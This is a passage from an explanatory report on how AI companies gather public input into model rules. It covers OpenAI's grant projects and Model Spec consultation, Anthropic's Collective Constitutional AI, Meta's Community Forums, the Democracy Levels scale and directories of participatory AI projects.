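The alternative can be any statement that anyone could write, which makes the guarantee unusually strong. But the proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and perfectly predicts how each person would rate it, and real models do neither. In a later test on survey answers about abortion, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o put 86.7 per cent of pairs of differing ratings in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4's statements for large groups tended to be bland, so the team had it write several candidates for smaller groups of like-minded people and chose the one with the best predicted ratings.

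In the November 2023 pilot, the team asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The process produced five statements from their answers, four about privacy and control over personal data and one about avoiding false information. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the team assigned 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 75 said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". None preferred a statement assigned to someone else. The pilot involved 200 people, fewer than the 500 OpenAI had asked for.

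The four similar statements are not necessarily a mistake, since 72 of the first 100 people had raised privacy, data security or user control without any prompting that the researchers could identify. But the wording of the task may have contributed to the high ratings. Each statement named "the most important rule" for chatbots and gave a reason, so people could endorse privacy without saying how much usefulness they would give up for it.

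Of the seven people whom the list represented less well, four did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the advantages of using all the available data outweighed the risks. Seven people are too few to be entitled to one of the list's five statements. But the first complaint is about whether companies would obey a rule, so resolving it would take an auditor or a regulator, whichever rules were chosen.

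Fish and colleagues also warn that participants could write answers to manipulate the language model, and that the model may be biased against some groups. They show that if people's opinions have enough structure, the model needs to read only a random sample of answers, so the method can work for a whole country. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel with the same main title, applies the approach to opinions on improving a city and to drug reviews.

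### Broad agreement and narrow questions

Both of those teams chose the subject before asking the public about it, but the Recursive Public project let participants help set the agenda. Its partners were the British think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, and vTaiwan, a volunteer community that has organised public consultations in Taiwan for about a decade. When vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, it made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part. The project takes its name from a 2008 book by Christopher Kelty, who used "recursive public" for groups that challenge existing powers by building working alternatives.

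*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a "recursive" project, in which the results of one consultation feed into the next. The project recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people through an international network, and 212 people in Taiwan. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The project first asked what the priorities for governing AI should be. Researchers and language models summarised the answers and picked out contentious subjects for a second round, which asked whether AI should change its answers on matters such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights to suit local laws and culture.

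| Consultation | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Human rights and local culture (Taiwan) | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Regional and cultural differences (young people) | 51 | 2 | 0 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree on broad aims, such as transparency, but that agreement may break down over narrower decisions. This is plausible, and they cite similar results elsewhere. Their own figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the three groups answered different questions and the young people may just have been harder to please.

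In the votes on local culture, majorities also backed two positions that can contradict each other, since Polis doesn't make anyone choose between them. Statements that AI should follow universal principles received 281 votes in favour and 86 against, and statements that it should adapt to local norms received 255 in favour and 104 against. The disagreement became visible in votes on more specific statements. Only 74 people agreed that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, and 195 disagreed. But 144 agreed that its answers in very religious countries should reflect local traditions, and 106 disagreed.

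At the demonstration day, the team reported that involving many kinds of people in decisions about global AI rules was popular. Pursuing superintelligence and focusing on risks to human survival were both much more divisive. If the team is right, public input will be hardest to use on the questions that matter most to AI safety.

The participants were not a representative sample, and the team did not claim otherwise. In the international group, 52 per cent lived in the United Kingdom, 52 per cent worked in or around AI, and about 65 per cent were men. Devine and colleagues defend this by saying that different groups should be able to join, including experts and the people a decision affects most. This approach makes sense for finding ideas and objections, but not for estimating how many people in the world hold a view.

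Devine and colleagues were more troubled that the pilot didn't end in a decision. Taiwan's parliament has usually made the decision after vTaiwan's consultations, but the pilot's results went to OpenAI, which had promised only to learn from them. Devine and colleagues wanted future consultations to lead to outcomes that matter to participants, such as a particular decision or a piece of legislation.

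### What OpenAI learned

OpenAI published its lessons in January 2024. The first was that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. A company therefore has to repeat its consultations or look for deeper values that change less. The participants seem to have expected this, since on average 85 per cent supported a clause in the Collective Dialogues policies that called for regular updates as AI develops. Changing opinion is another form of the pacing problem, because a rule may lose public support as well as technical accuracy.

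Recruiting a fair sample was also difficult. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. Online panels may therefore make a company's models look more popular than they are. Language was another barrier. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, tried to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, but speech-recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly in these languages.

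Another lesson was that a majority vote can leave small groups with strong views bitterly unhappy. The Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens over many statements or put most of them on the one issue they cared about. It found that people considered voting methods fairer and more democratic if the methods recorded how strongly voters felt and gave everyone an equal say.

OpenAI also described a tension between reaching consensus and representing diverse opinions. The Collective Dialogues method uses cross-group agreement, which produces rules that most people in every group can live with but may leave out what each group cares about most. Generative Social Choice uses proportional representation, which gives each large group its own statement, but the statements may conflict. A report to the company can include conflicting statements, but a model answering a question about vaccines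 needs one rule, or a way of choosing between rules for different users.

### From grants to the Model Spec

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was forming a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. In April 2024 Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said that OpenAI's superalignment team studied how to make systems much smarter than people follow human intentions, while his own team asked whose intentions those should be.

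Lee also distinguished four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people build with it, sharing the profits, and sharing the power to decide. He considered the last probably the most important because it affects the other three. For instance, the people in charge of a chatbot can withdraw its free version whenever they want.

His reasons for sharing power included trust, benefits for humanity and better sales in local markets. He also said that if models behaved as the public wanted, legislators would have less cause to take severe action. That is a sensible reason for a company to consult people. But consultation that makes a law seem unnecessary has partly replaced it, which fits awkwardly with OpenAI's earlier statement that the programme was no substitute for regulation.

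The team's work came to centre on the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and invited comments, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*. In February 2025, OpenAI announced a major revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and said it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input.

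OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a consultation of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. The participants did not review the Spec itself.

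They agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would agree about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that its model had already learned from data on human preferences, so the model may have ranked some answers as people would because of that training, and not because it was following the Spec.

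OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, such as that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of millions of people.

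OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks not visible in a single conversation, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It distinguished clarifying existing principles from changing them, and said it was less likely to alter the highest-ranking rules in the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content.

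The 2025 consultation changed OpenAI's rules, which the grant projects had not been required to do. In other ways it was less democratic than what OpenAI had asked for in 2023. Participants judged the answers separately, without deliberating, and OpenAI's staff decided the outcome. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals and concedes that it may have misinterpreted their views. Collective Dialogues had ended with 1,000 people voting on the finished text, and a similar vote would have been fairly cheap to add.

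OpenAI has continued to seek public input. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback, including collective alignment, to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves. By 2026, consultation had become one source of advice for the Model Spec, which OpenAI writes and can change.

### Old methods and new ones

Most of the democratic ideas in these projects are older than AI. Juries and citizens' assemblies have long used small groups to represent the public, and courts have relied on precedents for centuries. Konya and colleagues compare their cross-group score to the philosopher John Rawls's approach of judging a society by how it treats its worst-off members. Fish and colleagues relate their standard to a 1995 proposal by the political scientist Burt Monroe for electing representatives. Devine and colleagues trace Polis to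 the Occupy movement and the protests in Tahrir Square.

Language models, which are newer, write draft rules, predict votes and summarise thousands of comments, but these uses are not specific to governing AI. UN mediators held online dialogues in Libya, Yemen and Iraq, of the kind Konya and colleagues describe, before OpenAI announced the grants. A town council could use the Generative Social Choice method to choose between plans for a park.

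The parts made for AI mainly turn opinions into a model's behaviour. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team wanted developers to train models on its map of people's values, and OpenAI's model that ranks answers according to the Spec has no close counterpart in ordinary government. AI companies can also test rules in ways governments rarely can. OpenAI can give two groups of users different versions of a model and ask which they prefer, while a council can't easily apply two planning laws to randomly chosen halves of a town. However, those users wouldn't know how either version affected people outside the conversation.

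## How much power public input carries

After its 2025 consultation, OpenAI changed some of its rules for models, but it alone chose which changes to make. An organisation that consults the public can simply collect people's views, act on them, or hand over the decision. A town council that holds a meeting about closing a library collects residents' views. It acts on them if it keeps the library open because of what they said. The residents make the decision only if the council must follow their vote to keep the library open, even when it would rather save the money.

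Heeding public input is the hardest of these to observe. A company that announces changes after a consultation may have wanted them anyway, and outsiders rarely know what it would have done without the consultation. A change that the company had opposed, or that cost it money, would be better evidence that it heeded the public.

### Six levels of authority

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose the Democracy Levels, a scale that describes how much power has passed to a democratic process from a company or agency that could otherwise decide alone. They based it partly on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from a person to a machine. They call a process democratic if its participants are in some way equal at an essential stage, as in an election or a citizens' assembly.

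Their running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Who controls the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs | The public recommends, and the company interprets the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The public writes usable rules, which apply unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure set beforehand |
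| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the public's rules unless they are unlawful or unworkable |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A condition agreed in advance sets off a binding process, whether or not the company wants one |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes run, and check one another |

A company gives up a specific kind of control at each level it moves up. At L2 it loses the freedom to read what it wants into vague advice, because the public's text is ready to use and any veto is visible. At L3 it gives up the veto, at L4 the choice of when to ask, and at L5 control over how the process works. A company can be at different levels for different subjects, and it can limit a commitment, for instance by making a decision binding for two years.

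A higher level is not always better, since a company could bind itself to a decision that badly informed people made in a hurry. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately, with a list of questions they call a Democratic System Card. The questions cover three subjects:

- **The process itself.** Do the participants resemble the population? Do they know the relevant facts and have time to discuss them? Is their decision specific enough to carry out? Could an organised group rig it, and can outsiders follow what happened?
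- **The company's side.** Does the company share the information the participants need? Has it promised to comply, and can it bind itself legally and technically?
- **The public's trust.** Do people know about the process, accept it and have a fair chance to take part? Can watchdogs hold the company to its promise?

The card's result is a judgement, so two assessors could disagree. One worked example is an imaginary British assembly on AI persuasion, in which 100 people chosen by lot deliberate for 60 hours with help from experts and independent facilitators. The assembly would do well on discussion but less well on representation, because 100 people cannot include every combination of age, region and education. Even this careful process would be at L1, because the government promises only to reply in public.

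### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two draft answers is better. Those judgements help train the finished model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tried the same method with principles from the public.

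In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company could not match by race. The researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, the voting tool used in the Taiwanese consultations, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

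The researchers then had to turn these votes into a constitution:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.
2. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted.
3. Each statement received a score for cross-group agreement, found by multiplying the estimated share of supporters in one group by the share in the other.
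4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to "choose the response that" best fitted it.

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and they thought a text of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that the length of a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

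*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a move towards more participatory AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The rule was stricter than a simple majority, since a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3 per cent of each group supported it (neither share can exceed 100 per cent). The objection is stronger for strongly held minority views, because the researchers gave them no extra weight.

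About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. It also described what a model should do more often than what it should avoid.

To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and language, against 72.4 for the standard model, and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, against 85.2. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. Its lead was 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which normally means it would win about 53 comparisons in 100.

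The models also behaved differently on contentious subjects. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public model declined more often to give political opinions, so its answers matched the views of every American political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. This is roughly what people should expect when the rules they write for a model ask for impartiality.

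Huang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their exercise. They could not directly measure whether a model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them. The exercise also did not cover the company's own decisions, and Huang and colleagues worry that work like theirs might distract people from those decisions.

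Ovadya and colleagues say the experiment was arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic used the public's principles to train a research model and later used one of them, on respect for disability rights, in a model it released. The experiment might have reached L2 if Anthropic had announced beforehand how it would edit the results and on what grounds it could reject them.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles. While writing it, Anthropic sought advice from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. The 2023 experiment did not oblige the company to ask the public again.

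### Meta's forums

Meta has consulted larger groups through its Community Forums, which use Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, let the participants discuss the subject and question experts, and then survey them again to see how discussion affected their opinions.

Meta's forums began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation. A larger forum, on bullying in virtual worlds, had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. Meta chose the subject so that the forum could "advise on policy and product development" (*Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, 2022).

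The first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) reports 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site, one session covered what principles should guide how chatbots give advice, and another covered how chatbots should interact with people.

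*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) summarises the results for Meta, where Broxmeyer was governance director. A majority accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people knew about it. After the discussions, a majority also accepted human-like chatbots on the same condition. Opinions on some questions moved by as much as 20.5 per cent, often towards agreement.

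A company can interpret such results in different ways. One product team could treat the answer about past conversations as permission to store them, and another as a duty to warn users clearly each time. Broxmeyer wrote in her announcement that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings to help plan future work, but she named no product or policy that Meta had changed because of them. Ovadya and colleagues rated the forums at L1.

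Ovadya and colleagues put another Meta institution, the Oversight Board, much higher. This panel of appointed experts makes binding decisions about whether individual posts should stay on Meta's platforms, which they class as L4. Its advice on broader policy is not binding. The board does not represent the public, and the Meta forums that do have no power to overrule the company.

Later forums discussed AI agents rather than chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports that participants in October 2024 discussed how agents should personalise their help and interact with users. In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive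 or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more willing to let agents act if a person gave the final approval.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* claimed that the method gives the public "a greater say in decision-making". Meta's own term, "public consultation", is more accurate. The new forum involved more companies, but Meta said its purpose was still to help those companies understand what people expect, which is L1.

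### A model that fails its safety test

The public constitution and the forums addressed how AI products should behave, not whether a company should release them. Ovadya and colleagues think some release decisions may be suitable for democratic control, including what safety thresholds a more capable model must meet.

Suppose a company's policy allows a new model to give useful help with attacking a hospital's network in at most one trial out of 100. In the company's own test, the model does so in four out of 100. Managers want to release it anyway, with extra monitoring of users. At L1 and above, the company also has a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

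| Level | Who frames the question | Who decides | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Managers | Managers | Managers or the company's board |
| L1 | Managers, if they choose to ask the panel | Managers, after hearing the panel's advice | Managers or the board |
| L2 | Managers, who call the panel and set its task | The panel, unless managers step in | Managers, but only by a procedure set in advance |
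| L3 | Managers, who call the panel and set its task | The panel | Nobody in the company, unless an agreed process finds the decision unlawful or unworkable |
| L4 | A standing rule that sends every failed test to the panel | The panel | The same as at L3 |
| L5 | Public bodies that write and revise the standing rule | The panel | Another public body, such as an appeals panel |

Courts and regulators keep their authority at every level. If a regulator has banned the model, the ban still applies even if the panel votes to release it.

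The table shows why a binding vote can carry less power than it seems to. At L3, managers could ask the panel whether to release the model with weekly or daily monitoring, and the model would be released either way. At L4, a standing rule could fix the options as release, delay or cancellation before anyone knows which model is involved or how much money is at stake. The rule could also keep the model off the market until the panel has decided.

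But L4 makes the test result more important, and the company still runs the test. Managers who want to avoid the panel could make the test easier, or repeat it until the model passes. The citizens would need someone else to check the results, such as the outside auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

The choice of citizens matters too. A panel drawn from the company's customers would include many people who stand to gain from the release and few who run hospitals. If the company sells the model in 50 countries, a panel drawn from only one leaves out most of the people at risk.

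### Companies that set the agenda

The main complaint about existing public input exercises is that the company chooses the subject and makes the final decision. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues this in the essay *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*. It says OpenAI's grant programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good" because participants only gave advice and the work had no connection to decisions about releasing models.

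The essay is right about the limits of the programme but less fair about its purpose. It argues that OpenAI was really asking how systems like its own could improve democracy. That was not the purpose of the grants, although many of the teams did use language models to run their consultations.

The Odyssean Institute also criticises the public constitution for affecting only one part of a model's training, so that participants had no say in the rest. It lists statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that the organisers had told participants too little about the task. Some of the examples support this, and Huang and colleagues agree that participants would have benefited from discussion and from seeing how models behave. But another listed statement, that a model should say when it doesn't know, is a sensible response to a well-known fault in language models.

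Ovadya and colleagues defend imperfect exercises as practice, because organisations need experience before they can hand over important decisions, and taking on too much at once can backfire. They think it is often more useful to compare a company with its past conduct or its rivals than with an ideal. This defence is reasonable for a first attempt, but weaker for a company that holds one advisory forum after another. The levels are useful because they make that lack of progress easy to see.

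Another objection to public input is that governments should make these decisions. The Odyssean Institute cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who would rather make government administration more democratic than add more public participation in AI. Ovadya and colleagues answer that regulation is essential but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems, can act sooner and operate across borders, and some governments are undemocratic.

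They also tell companies that democratic processes cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact or being broken up under competition law. Like Teddy Lee's argument at OpenAI, this treats consultation partly as a way to avoid regulation. But consultation and regulation can be combined. For example, the ministers who would set the acceptable risk under the British committee's plan could ask a citizens' panel what that risk should be.

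### The power to object

A panel can make a mistake, or never hear from the people its decision harms. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge decisions as well as contribute to them. Discussions designed to reach agreement can hide that someone was left out. The company also usually decides which recommendations are feasible.

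Their example of effective challenge is the Australian government's "robodebt" scheme, which used an automated system to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often unlawfully. Its errors came to light through individual complaints, social media campaigns, press reports that began with a whistleblower, group lawsuits, and investigations by an ombudsman, parliamentary committees and finally a royal commission. The people affected could challenge the scheme without waiting for the department that ran it to consult them.

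Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for this kind of challenge, and each would matter to a hospital that opposed the release of the model in the example.

*People must be able to organise.* A single hospital may lack the money and expertise to take on an AI company, but a national association of hospitals might have both. Most existing appeal procedures handle individual complaints, so an association may have no formal way to use them. Cohen and Suzor suggest making it easier for groups to bring cases in the public interest. They admit that this helps only if the law sets limits that a court can enforce.

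Power should be divided so that several people or bodies, including some inside the company, can question a decision. In one of Cohen and Suzor's examples, a production manager at a drug company who wants to override a bad quality control result needs the chief executive's approval. An AI company could copy this rule. Its head would then have to sign a document saying that the model had failed its safety test and that she was releasing it anyway, so she could not later claim that nobody had told her.

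*Critics need independent information.* A hospital association cannot object to a failed test it has never heard of. A right to challenge a release therefore depends on disclosure rules, or on auditors who may publish what they find.

The people inside the company also need protection. Cohen and Suzor describe several ethics bodies that failed for lack of it. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after it changed owners. Many members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced taser-armed drones without consulting them. Cohen and Suzor recommend posts established by law, protection against arbitrary dismissal, and appointment by shareholders or independent committees rather than managers.

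More ways to object also mean more delay, and rich organisations can use them too. A rival developer might fund a campaign against a safe model. Cohen and Suzor would let groups qualify to object by meeting objective criteria instead of by invitation. This would keep out some frivolous objectors, but not a well-funded competitor with a plausible case.

### What a majority should decide

The writer Andy Masley thinks, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, that people use the word "democratic" too loosely and that some of these uses are dangerous. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, from homogenising democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. Suppose a town is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, and its Muslims want to build a mosque. If every new building needs a majority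 vote, the mosque will probably never be built.

Masley applies this to proposals that AI models should reflect public opinion. He points to polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. He is glad that the main chatbots don't reflect that view. He expects that a public vote on models' values would make the models much more conservative. He would rather see communities with different beliefs build their own models.

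The public constitution is some evidence against his prediction. Participants voted on how a model should behave rather than what it should believe, and they favoured objectivity. The resulting model was more willing than the standard one to defend the scientific consensus, at least in the examples the researchers reported. But this was one experiment in one country, and its cut-off excluded the most divisive statements. A vote on whether chatbots should teach evolution might have gone differently.

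Masley also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on an ethics board that Google set up with nine outside members. The board had no legal power to block a technology, but it still collapsed within about a week amid protests over one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people. Suleyman concluded that sharing control means sitting down with people whose views one strongly opposes. Masley is less willing to do so over the values of a private chatbot, which people can choose not to use if they dislike it.

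He takes a different view of grave risks. He thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over dangerous technology, just as they should over whether their neighbours can own nuclear weapons. This fits the criteria Ovadya and colleagues give for handing a decision to the public. They say the case for doing so is stronger when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, when those outsiders cannot opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process.

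By these criteria, the case for a binding public decision is fairly weak when the question is whether a chatbot should sound human, because people can choose different chatbots. The case is strong when the question is whether to release a model that testing found would help attackers, because patients in a hospital cannot opt out of an attack on it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have mostly used their public input exercises for questions of the first kind.

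### Speed and expertise

Some safety decisions are too urgent for a citizens' panel, such as how to respond when an AI agent is breaking into another company's network. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm leaves too little time for a panel to deliberate. Ovadya and colleagues accept that emergencies call for a lower level of public control. The public could still help write the emergency rules beforehand and review how staff used them afterwards.

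A failed test before release is usually less urgent, because the company can keep the model off the market. The imaginary British assembly needs 60 hours of meetings, and each Collective Dialogues consultation took about two weeks. A two-week delay would be shorter than the delay Anthropic chose in November 2026, but it would still cost money and might help rivals that had not accepted the same rule.

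Ovadya and colleagues also consider the objection that the public doesn't understand AI. They agree that citizens should not make technical decisions, any more than they should diagnose patients, but point out that many decisions about AI depend on values. Citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex subjects after hearing from experts.

In the example, specialists should judge whether the test was sound, how often real attackers would succeed and how well the monitoring would work. The panel could then decide whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk. In practice, the two tasks overlap, because someone has to decide what counts as "useful help", and a definition that sounds technical could reduce the number of failures counted from four to zero. The panel would therefore need to hear from experts the company did not choose, and be able to ask why they disagree with the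 company's experts.

### Changing the company itself

A panel that meets once has little influence over what managers do afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests changing how AI companies are owned and run so that people other than executives and investors have lasting power. Its proposals go well beyond the constitution experiment the organisation ran with Anthropic.

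The table applies its main options to the model that failed its test.

| Option | What it could do about the release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees on the board or on a works council | Argue or vote against it | Employees who own shares may profit from it |
| A council of experts and members of the public, with a seat on the board | Vote against it | The other directors can outvote it |
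| An evaluation jury of experts | Score how serious the test result is | Managers may ignore the score |
| A perpetual purpose trust, which owns the company and must serve a stated mission | Put the mission ahead of profit | Investors may be unwilling to fund the company |
| A golden share, which gives an outside organisation a veto over certain decisions | Block it | It covers only the violations listed in advance |

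Most of these arrangements have precedents. German workers have long elected members of company boards, and the clothing company Patagonia belongs to a purpose trust. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary ones. A trust chooses part of Anthropic's board, an arrangement the Collective Intelligence Project calls promising but unproven.

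The options differ in how much power they give and to whom. A golden share comes closest to a binding decision, but a charity that held one would not necessarily represent the public better than Meta's Oversight Board does. A council chosen partly by lot would be more representative, but with a single seat it could only persuade. A company could combine the two by letting the council decide when to use the golden share. The company would also have to list releasing a model that had failed a safety test as one of the violations.

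Formal power can still fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had legal control of the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff threatened to resign, investors objected, and he was soon reinstated. Cohen and Suzor note that the board had not given specific and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. A citizens' panel that blocked a profitable release would face the same pressure from staff and investors. Its decision would have a better chance of holding if the panel had published its evidence and reasons, and if a court could enforce it.

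## What maps of the field contribute

An ecosystem map is a maintained catalogue or chart of the organisations, tools, needs and gaps in a field, meant to bring scattered information together. Someone setting up a citizens' panel on AI, for example, would first need to know who has already run one, which tools worked and who might fund another. That information is hard to gather because universities, charities, companies and city governments have all tried to involve the public in decisions about AI, and they often describe similar work in different words.

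Even funders find this work hard to follow. For *AI and Democracy* (2026), Shevin, Born and Kirby interviewed 40 funders, researchers, campaigners and technologists for the Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy. When they asked about "the field", a typical reply was "What field?" One funder said that funders could not agree on what the problem was. Another compared the work to whack-a-mole and said the landscape looked different every six months. But a third said there was definitely a field by now, even if people used different names for it.

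Suppose two foundations can each fund one project. Software that recruits representative panels would be worth 10 to the field, and software that translates their discussions would be worth 8. A second version of either would add only 2. If both foundations choose the recruitment software without knowing each other's plans, the field gains 12. If they know each other's plans, they can fund one of each, and the field gains 18.

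Information may be all these foundations need, because neither wants to pay for a duplicate. Their problem is easier than that of Alder and Birch, the two developers who would race even if each knew exactly what the other was doing.

Overlap is not always wasteful, though. OpenAI funded two similar projects, Collective Dialogues and Generative Social Choice, and the contrast between their methods was among the grant programme's more useful results. A funder who saw both on a map of the field might have rejected one as a duplicate.

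### Directories of projects

The Civic Tech Field Guide, a crowdsourced directory of technology for civic purposes, had 56 entries on its *Governance of AI* page in June 2026. The page covers projects that aim to improve and democratise society's control over AI. The entries include a US Senate bill on how the government buys AI, a modification of the computer game *Civilization V* that adds a superintelligent AI, and LawZero, a non-profit that designs safer AI systems. Another entry is about overdue repairs to Canada's infrastructure, and its description doesn't mention AI.

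Such a broad listing helps readers discover things they would not have thought to search for, but it is less useful for choosing between them because most entries are little more than a name and a sentence or two of description.

Shevin and colleagues end their report with a directory of more than 130 organisations, mostly American, in 17 categories. Their interviewees and other people close to the research recommended the entries. This method finds groups that insiders respect but can miss those they have never met. Some interviewees also work for organisations on the list, such as the Collective Intelligence Project. It appears with METR under "Auditing & Evaluation", although it mainly consults the public and METR measures what models can do. Shevin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are imperfect and call the list illustrative.

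*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, has a stricter standard for entry. It combines an earlier review of 95 projects with further searches. To qualify, a project needs public documents showing how affected people, community representatives or frontline workers could influence decisions about an AI system. A press release is not enough, and neither is user testing that gives people no influence. Software that helps people deliberate qualifies only if the public helped shape or govern the software itself.

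The atlas also records the stage at which people took part. A project can count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Experiments like Anthropic's public constitution, which affected how a model was trained, therefore seem to be rare. But Mushkani warns that the atlas reflects only what organisations have documented publicly. It could omit companies that consulted people about training but published nothing about it.

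Mushkani grades the evidence for each entry. Of the 131 projects, 98 have an A, 8 a B and 25 a C, and the atlas marks 24 as candidates for further review. The grades measure how well the documents support an entry, so a project with an A may still have done little good.

### Charts of needs and gaps

A funder may care more about what is missing than about what exists. The AI & Democracy Foundation, a Californian non-profit headed by Aviv Ovadya, keeps a Democratic Capabilities Gap Map for this purpose. According to the foundation's description, quoted in the Living Library's governance digest entry *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, the map tracks the abilities, products and research still needed to make public deliberation good enough for decisions about AI. It builds on the Democratic System Card that Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2025, so it covers qualities such as whether a process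 is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate.

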